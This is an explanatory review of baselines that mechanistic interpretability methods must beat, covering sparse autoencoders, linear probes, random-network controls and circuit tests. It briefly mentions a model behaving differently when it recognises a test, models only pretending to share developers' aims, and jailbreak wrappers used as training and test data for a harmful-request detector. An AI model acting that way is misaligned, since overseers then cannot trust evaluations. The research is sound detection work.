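# Simple baselines that mechanistic explanations of neural networks must outperform

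## What is a baseline for a mechanistic explanation, and why demand one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network, look for parts with a recognisable function, and describe how those parts combine to produce some behaviour. This description is called a mechanistic explanation. For example, an explanation might say that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests because a particular internal pattern grows strong whenever the chatbot receives one.

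*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, ties understanding a network to being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms, whether to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. This standard is demanding, but accurate predictions alone don't show that the explanation contributed to them. Suppose a researcher uses an explanation of a chatbot to predict its refusals and is right nine times in ten. A colleague who has only read a few hundred of the chatbot's past answers might do just as well, in which case the explanation may have contributed nothing. The colleague's score is a baseline, which is the result that a simpler method, or a deliberately empty one, gets on the same task. An explanation should be judged by how much it improves on that result.

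### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that researchers often use for this work, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers.

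A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly work with directions instead of explaining those numbers one at a time. A direction is a vector of the same length as the activation. To measure how strongly the activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. They hope that concepts correspond to directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for the view that some concepts do, and substantial evidence against the view that all of them do.

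The easiest way to find a direction is to start with labelled examples. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. The difference-in-means method is simpler. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. Researchers can also use the same direction for steering, which means changing the model's output towards a chosen concept. They add the vector to the activations while the model runs, which may shift the text it produces. People also steer models without editing activations directly, by writing a prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

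All of these start from a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such starting point. It is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to take activations apart into a large dictionary of directions and put them together again. Write $x$ for an activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $z$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

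Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $f$ makes most entries of $z$ zero; a common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions, with the entries of $z$ as the weights, plus a constant. One entry of the dictionary is a latent. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

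$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $z$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Training could lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, so researchers usually hold each column at length one. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

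*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applies an SAE to the larger model Gemma-2-9B. The SAE has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on a typical token. The researchers had a language model write short labels for some of the latents, and it labelled latent 12274 "mentions of living rooms". When the model processes a sentence about a living room, entry 12274 of $z$ takes a positive value, and the decoder adds that multiple of column 12274 to the total. But when the researchers picked out the eight latents whose average activity differed most between sentences with and without the phrase "living room", one of them had the label "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

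### The missing answer key

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team are unsure that a single true list exists. Without one to check SAEs against, researchers used proxies, quantities that are easy to compute and might track how well an SAE recovers the model's concepts.

The usual measure of an SAE is reconstruction error, often reported as explained variance, which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly. Another measure is the plausibility of the labels given to its latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a standard way to score this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model reads up to 15 passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. A separate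 copy of the model then reads 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and uses the description to predict which ones do. Its accuracy is the latent's score. Smith and colleagues note that averaging these scores over randomly drawn latents can mislead, because an incomprehensible latent that is active on many tokens counts the same as one that is rarely active.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the reconstruction proxy on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, combined about 20 at a time to make artificial activations, and trained four types of SAE on the results, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true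 directions, almost all from among the most frequent, while the TopK type recovered 43%. SAEs with equal reconstruction scores therefore differed widely in how many true features they found. The percentages should not be applied to language models, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another and real features are not. Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

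*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar problem in Google DeepMind's own work. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but they could not say how much a smaller but non-zero error would help, or how low the error had to be before SAEs became useful for any particular purpose.

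Smith and colleagues had by then also judged SAEs by another standard. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as telling whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, then they "should enable us to do something new today". So they chose a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability, detecting harmful requests, and compared SAEs on it with well-built alternatives. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had done slightly worse, provided they used a different method, and a failure would still leave a test for later SAEs. The SAEs did worse than linear probes.

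A weakness in this reasoning is that a new technique can lose to a baseline because of flaws that are later fixed. Smith and colleagues concede that fixable flaws are extremely hard to tell from fundamental ones. A single loss is therefore weak evidence, and repeated losses on different tasks are harder to dismiss, though researchers still dispute what they prove.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that such comparisons were slow to arrive because of incentives. In mainstream machine learning, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, whereas an interpretability paper can be accepted for novelty alone. Their checklist for the field includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues also list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults, and under their protocol researchers name the baselines before they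 apply the method. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards.

### Three kinds of baseline

A random control is the same analysis run on something that holds no learned structure, such as a network with random weights. It tests whether an explanation describes what the network learned or what the analyst's tools would have found anywhere. Korznikov and colleagues note that in an SAE dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and they use SAEs with parts frozen at random values as controls. Probes have had a control of this type since 2019, called a control task, in which the researcher trains the probe on random labels for the inputs. Barez and colleagues define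 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also fits the random labels with 90% accuracy, its selectivity is 5 points, and most of its accuracy on the real task may come from its capacity to memorise. Someone who claims that a certain set of components causes a behaviour should likewise delete that set, then delete a random set of the same size, and compare the damage.

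Beating a random control shows that a finding has some structure, but not that it is useful. To test usefulness, researchers should compare it with a simpler method for the same task: a linear probe for detection, or a prompt or fine-tuning for steering. Google DeepMind follows this approach under the name "method minimalism". Its researchers first try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only when those fail. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently when it recognised a test. A steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and SAEs did not beat it. Steering vectors are also a white-box method, because they use the model's activations, gradients or weights. Losing to a simpler method can therefore count against SAEs without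 counting against white-box methods in general.

A behavioural surrogate is a black-box predictor, built only from observations of a model's inputs and outputs. Comparing a mechanistic explanation with it shows whether looking inside the model improves prediction. If the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour on a set of inputs as well as the explanation does, the explanation adds nothing to prediction on those inputs, even if it is true. Barez and colleagues propose a related measure for human readers, the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it. The result depends heavily on what the people without the explanation receive. If they get nothing, even a poor explanation may appear useful because it conveys a few facts about how the model tends to behave. A fairer test would give them a comparable number of the model's past answers.

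### What makes a comparison fair

The explanation and the baseline need the same labelled data and the same number of runs of the model under study. The comparison must also be fair to the more complicated method. When the SAEs of Smith and colleagues did badly, the team suspected that it had put them at a disadvantage by using ones trained on ordinary text for a task about chats. It retrained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both versions improved, but neither closed the gap with the baseline, which makes the negative result much more believable.

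Tuning deserves the same care, because a researcher who has spent six months on a new technique will know its settings far better than those of the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten configurations of each of their five baseline methods. They split their data into a training part, a validation part for choosing among methods, and a held-out test part for the final score. To simulate a practitioner choosing among methods, they picked the baseline that did best on each dataset's validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. If SAEs help, the test score should rise. Had they instead tried many SAEs and kept whichever scored best on the test data, SAEs could have won by luck alone.

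The procedure fails when validation data do not resemble test data, as with out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those a method was fitted on. For such inputs, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with a single baseline.

A task can also be too easy to show differences between methods. If a linear probe already gets 99% of cases right, no other method can do noticeably better. To make their task harder, Smith and colleagues wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and put others inside innocent questions, such as how many words the text contained. They saved some wrappers for the final test, and where jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, they trained on the weaker ones.

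SAEs also take much more compute to train than linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each SAE on 500 million tokens of text, even for models of modest size. A linear probe takes almost no compute once the activations and labels exist. But a single trained SAE can be used for many concepts, and anyone can download published SAEs for several open models, so a fair comparison depends on how often people will reuse each SAE.

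To see how the rules apply, suppose a team wants to detect prompts that ask for medical advice. It measures each method by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The team tries 40 SAE set-ups, reports the one that does best on the 300 test prompts, and compares it with a linear probe on default settings.

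| Procedure | SAE probe | Linear probe | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE chosen on test data, linear probe untuned | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.05 |
| SAE chosen on validation data, linear probe untuned | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.03 |
| Both tuned and chosen on validation data | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.01 |

Picking the luckiest of 40 set-ups accounted for 0.02 of the original gain in AUROC. The rest disappeared when the team gave the linear probe 40 tries as well, mostly varying the penalty on large weights. With 150 positive and 150 negative test prompts, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the linear probe's final lead of 0.01 is too small to be a reason to prefer it, though it does need less compute.

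## Would the same explanation appear in a random network?

The easiest baseline for an explanation to beat is a system with nothing to find, such as a random network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans with a method that was standard at the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as significantly predictive of the emotions in the photographs. The scientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results in which an analysis produces a plausible explanation of a neural network with random weights.

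In one of the first such tests, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. When they replaced the classifiers' trained weights with random ones, some of the maps still looked plausible. A map that looks equally good with and without training is poor evidence of what the network learned.

Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which remains popular. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 71% had used feature attribution. Only 38% had relied on any sanity check, and 24% had either assumed the explanation was faithful to the model or not tested whether it was.

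### Control tasks and random networks for probes

A probe can do well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model represents parts of speech. She trains a linear probe to label tokens as nouns, verbs and so on, and it gets 94% of tokens right in new sentences. For the control task, she gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "river" might always count as a pronoun, and trains another linear probe on these tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. It gets 71% right, so the selectivity is 94 − 71 = 23 points. A bigger probe with a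 hidden layer gets 96% on the real task and 92% on the control task, so its selectivity is only 4 points. The linear probe is therefore better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech, even though it is less accurate.

A control task scrambles the labels but keeps the trained network. To test whether training the network made any difference, researchers can instead randomize its weights and use the real labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so the average activation for a sentence depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn that sentences with "awful"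 in them tend to be negative.

To turn this into a statistical test, a researcher can run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ random versions of it. If $b$ of the random versions score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the group that ran the BERT demonstration applied a test of this type to probes, some of the apparent discoveries disappeared and the effects in standard analyses shrank substantially. More specific controls include randomising one block of the network or using a copy saved partway through training.

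A probe that does better on the trained network than on a random one shows that training made a property easier to read from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, because a probe can detect information that later layers don't use.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of the models. The versions differed in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

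| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | The model's starting values | The model's starting values |
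| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents. The researchers then marked tokens in passages and asked the language model to use the label to judge which passages had the right tokens marked. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures, including explained variance, were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes where they tried it.

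Individual latents help explain the high scores. At layer 12 of the step-0 model, one latent's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", some about coaches and some about shoes. At layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model, another latent responded to the letter string "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label nevertheless described what sounds like an abstract concept, nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

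One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay lower and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents something abstract, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its labels were useless.

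The label scores of trained and random models overlapped more as the models got larger. In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively poorly. Anthropic researchers had also found in 2023 that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues added a random control to *SAEBench* (2024), their suite of eight kinds of test for SAEs, and got a more favourable result. SAEs for the trained version of Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for a random version. The exception was a test in which researchers delete the latents most relevant to one concept and check whether only the linear probe for that concept gets worse. Probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with, so changes in their accuracy are hard to compare with changes in the trained model.

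Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed most of their tests to compare SAEs on the same model. A trained network probably represents professions or product types more clearly than a random one, which would help almost any method that looks for those concepts. The trained network's higher scores therefore show that the tests respond to training, but not how much the SAE contributed.

### What a random network still contains

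A defender of SAEs can reply that a random network isn't empty, because it is still processing real text. Any given passage involves only a few of the many things that people write about. Let $z$ be a list of these things, with most entries zero, and suppose that the input vectors are

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

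$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same and is still mostly zeros. An SAE trained on the output could find the same structure as in the input. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so this account is simplified.

Heap and colleagues also tested whether random networks create such structure themselves. They generated one artificial dataset from sparse features and another from Gaussian noise. SAEs needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally accurately. This difference was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a small random network, which suggests that the outputs of random networks are fairly easy to describe sparsely whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. The experiments don't show whether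 preserved or newly created structure explains more of the results on language models.

This reply defends the SAE's accuracy well. The "trainers" latent does respond to the word "trainers", and the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. But the reply doesn't justify using label scores as evidence of learned computation, because the structure of the text can produce similar scores.

The control may be easier to pass with other kinds of data. An earlier study of transformers trained on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a word like "serendipitous" is rare and closely tied to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

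### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the SAE. In one control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weight matrix, so that random directions largely determined which text activated each latent, and trained the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

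They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures: explained variance, the accuracy of latents' labels, sparse probing, and causal editing. In sparse probing, researchers train a linear classifier to detect a concept from only the one or five most relevant latents. In causal editing, they replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The editing score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

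The following results are for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

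The paper's main claim is that the controls match trained SAEs in label accuracy (0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the best control differs by measure, and no single control in the table comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The fixed decoder scored the 0.69 in sparse probing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 in causal editing.

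The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction having a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$. They infer that the SAE can't have learned the model's real features. However, suppose a decoder direction starts at $r$ and a real feature $u$ is at right angles to it. Training can move the direction to

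$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which respects the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction that has moved this far has learned a lot about $u$. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum for such a feature to about 0.31. Sparse probing with one latent then fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These small losses are better evidence for the researchers' concern than the original control.

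A label describes the text that activates a latent, and the encoder determines which text that is. The soft-frozen SAE had a freely trained encoder, so its label score of 0.88 is weak evidence of whether random latents look interpretable. The fixed encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

In causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores may be nearly equal because neither the SAE nor the controls could make the edit.

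With three training runs per SAE, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With so few runs, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. The results show that an SAE with random directions can score respectably on these measures, not that training an SAE achieves nothing. In sparse probing, where guessing gets 0.50, the SAE with a fixed random decoder beat guessing by 0.19 and the trained SAE beat it by 0.22.

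In the first version of their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised paper, which they describe as a critique of evaluation, they conclude only that existing measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This narrower conclusion fits the numbers better. It also gives designers of new SAEs a clear target, because beating these controls by a wide margin would be stronger evidence that an SAE had learned something.

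### SAE latents against raw neurons

Another simple control is to use the network's own neurons instead of SAE features. Neurons are not random, but finding them takes no extra training, so an SAE should improve on them. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this with causal editing in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tried to change the country that the model assigned to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For each method, they trained a mask to select which features to replace with values from another city.

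They tested four published SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to distributed alignment search, which learns suitable directions from examples of the desired edits. The SAEs learned their directions without such examples, so doing worse than that method is weaker evidence against them than failing to improve clearly on neurons.

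SAEs do better when the test is whether a latent responds to a single concept. *Steering LLMs?* cites a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues, who found that SAE latents were more specific in this sense than individual neurons. These results are compatible because a latent may respond to mentions of France more cleanly than any neuron does, while the model's answer about Paris depends on information the latent doesn't contain.

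### Circuits against random circuits

A circuit is a set of components in a network that is thought to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. The result needs a baseline, because a large enough set of components might preserve the behaviour no matter which components it included.

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit made up of 20 of a model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The model keeps 85% of its performance on the task when the other 124 heads are disabled. The researcher then draws 99 random sets of 20 heads and repeats the test with each. If the best random set keeps 40%, the formula from the probe test gives $p = 0.01$, and luck is a poor explanation of the circuit's success. If ten of the random sets keep at least 85%, $p = 0.11$,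 and the claim that these particular heads matter is much weaker.

Outperforming random sets of heads would be a modest result. If the task needs a few particular heads, most random sets will miss at least one of them, so even a rough guess at the circuit could easily beat them. A stricter control applies the whole circuit-finding procedure to a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained even when they kept only those that preserved the behaviour and contained no unnecessary parts.

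Networks often have several ways to produce the same output. If either of two groups of heads can do a task alone, a circuit built from either group will beat random circuits of the same size. But disabling one group may change nothing, because the other compensates. A researcher who finds only one group would wrongly predict that disabling it stops the behaviour, even though the circuit passes the random-circuit test. More varied interventions, such as swapping activations between different inputs, can sometimes distinguish between the candidate explanations. When they can't, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

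## Do sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than a linear probe?

An SAE can outperform random controls and still be of little practical use, because people can already use a linear probe to detect concepts in a model's activations. If an SAE separates activations into the concepts that a model uses, a detector built from a few of its latents should have some advantage over a probe trained on the raw activations.

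Few people expected SAEs to beat linear probes on plentiful, clean data. An SAE computes its latents from the activation and loses some information, so a linear probe on the activation itself has at least as much information to use. The case for SAEs was about harder conditions, such as having few labelled examples. An activation in Gemma-2-9B contains about 3,500 numbers, and a linear probe has a weight for each. With 100 labelled examples, some choice of weights will almost always classify all 100 correctly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score is little evidence that the probe detects the concept. A probe restricted to 16 latents chosen in advance would almost never fit random labels. If one of those latents responds to the right concept, the probe should rely on it and have little capacity to fit chance patterns in the examples.

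In practice, researchers use the labels to pick latents from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. With few examples, some irrelevant latents will separate the two groups by chance, which reduces the autoencoder's advantage. Experiments are needed to measure how much of it remains.

### A trial on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are deliberately hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

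To build an SAE probe, they first passed these activations through the SAE's encoder. For each latent $i$, they then compared its average value in the positive training examples with its average value in the negative ones:

$$d_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j\in +} z_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j\in -} z_{j,i}\,\right|$$

Here $z_{j,i}$ is the value of latent $i$ for example $j$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Computing $d_i$ applies the difference-in-means method to one latent at a time. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest $d_i$ and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on those values alone. Probes with 128 latents were more accurate, but those with 16 were easier to interpret and less prone to overfitting.

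The baselines, which all used the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues then asked whether adding SAE probes to these options would improve test results for a practitioner who chooses methods by validation score.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this hypothetical practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The next tests used harder conditions, where the theory predicted a gain.

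| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average gain from SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | None |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes | None |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | None |
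| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | None; SAE probes often did worse |

A small set of meaningful latents should have helped most when data was scarce. With only a handful of examples, several methods usually had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. The imaginary practitioner therefore often used an SAE by default, but this brought no average improvement. The researchers concede that offering several SAE probes at once could hurt SAEs, since each is another chance to pick a probe that only does well on validation data. But SAE probes also trailed logistic regression on average in a direct comparison.

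The average hides individual datasets on which SAE probes did win, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones those will be. The scarce-data, imbalance and noise tests gave the same overall result on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with SAEs from a different group, although a few datasets favoured SAEs more than any had in Gemma.

To check whether the SAEs had done poorly because they were too old, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better in probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Much of the work on those designs aimed to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, and those gains did not clearly improve detection.

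### The "living room" latent in French

The changed inputs produced the clearest example of how an SAE probe fails. The best latent for the "living room" dataset had a label describing mentions of living rooms. Used alone as a detector, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences. Together, the label and score would reasonably suggest that the SAE had found the concept of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the test sentences into French, and the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64. They suspected that it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea, so they had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one. Its label was accurate for the text the labelling model had seen, but did not show where the latent would stop working.

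Probes with several latents might also have done poorly on changed inputs because they relied partly on irrelevant latents, such as the scientific-equipment latent among the top eight for this dataset. The researchers asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the eight by how relevant their labels sounded, and removed the least relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on French sentences by only 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, and failed on one about whether a historical figure was a politician. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the changed inputs. Used alone, the scientific-equipment latent scored 0.65 on the French sentences, about the same as the living-room latent, so how relevant a label sounded was a poor guide to how well the latent would work on translated text.

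The SAEs may have failed because their training text was mostly English. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the study's two lead researchers, gave this explanation for similar failures in an earlier post about the same project. They found a latent that detected the phrase "control group" perfectly in English but did not detect it in Spanish, German or French. An SAE trained on more languages might learn a more general latent. However, a linear probe trained on the same English examples, with no French, usually did better on the translated datasets. The model's activations evidently contained information common to English and French sentences that the SAE's most relevant latents did not capture.

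### Harmful requests in disguise

In a Google DeepMind study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues used out-of-distribution examples as the main test. They studied the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another, and they used a further 1,014 examples for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, including one of innocent requests that sound dangerous.

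The researchers used four of their jailbreaks in training, mostly role-play instructions plus one string of machine-generated characters, and saved two for the final test. They also saved two harmless wrappers, which asked the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words. A detector that had learned only what the training disguises looked like should have failed this test.

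The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. This surprised the researchers almost as much as the SAEs' performance did, because harmful intent seems complicated to detect with a single direction.

A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data perfectly. SAE probes with several latents were almost perfect on new examples of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The original prediction was the reverse, that sparse probes might do slightly worse on familiar data but generalise better. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

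Some of the problem was information that the SAEs had discarded. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$, so that the probe could use every latent at once and sparsity was no longer a handicap. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The discarded information therefore mattered mainly when the inputs changed, and a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss.

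The study is weaker evidence against SAEs than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, the baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE could improve on it by at most 0.001, which is too little to matter. Second, the linear probe benefited from the researchers' inspection of SAE latents. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers also noticed formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed the formatting cues before training either kind of probe. Without that inspection, the linear probe would presumably have learned some of these shortcuts and generalised less well. However, Kantamneni and colleagues later used only a linear probe to find similar flaws in other datasets.

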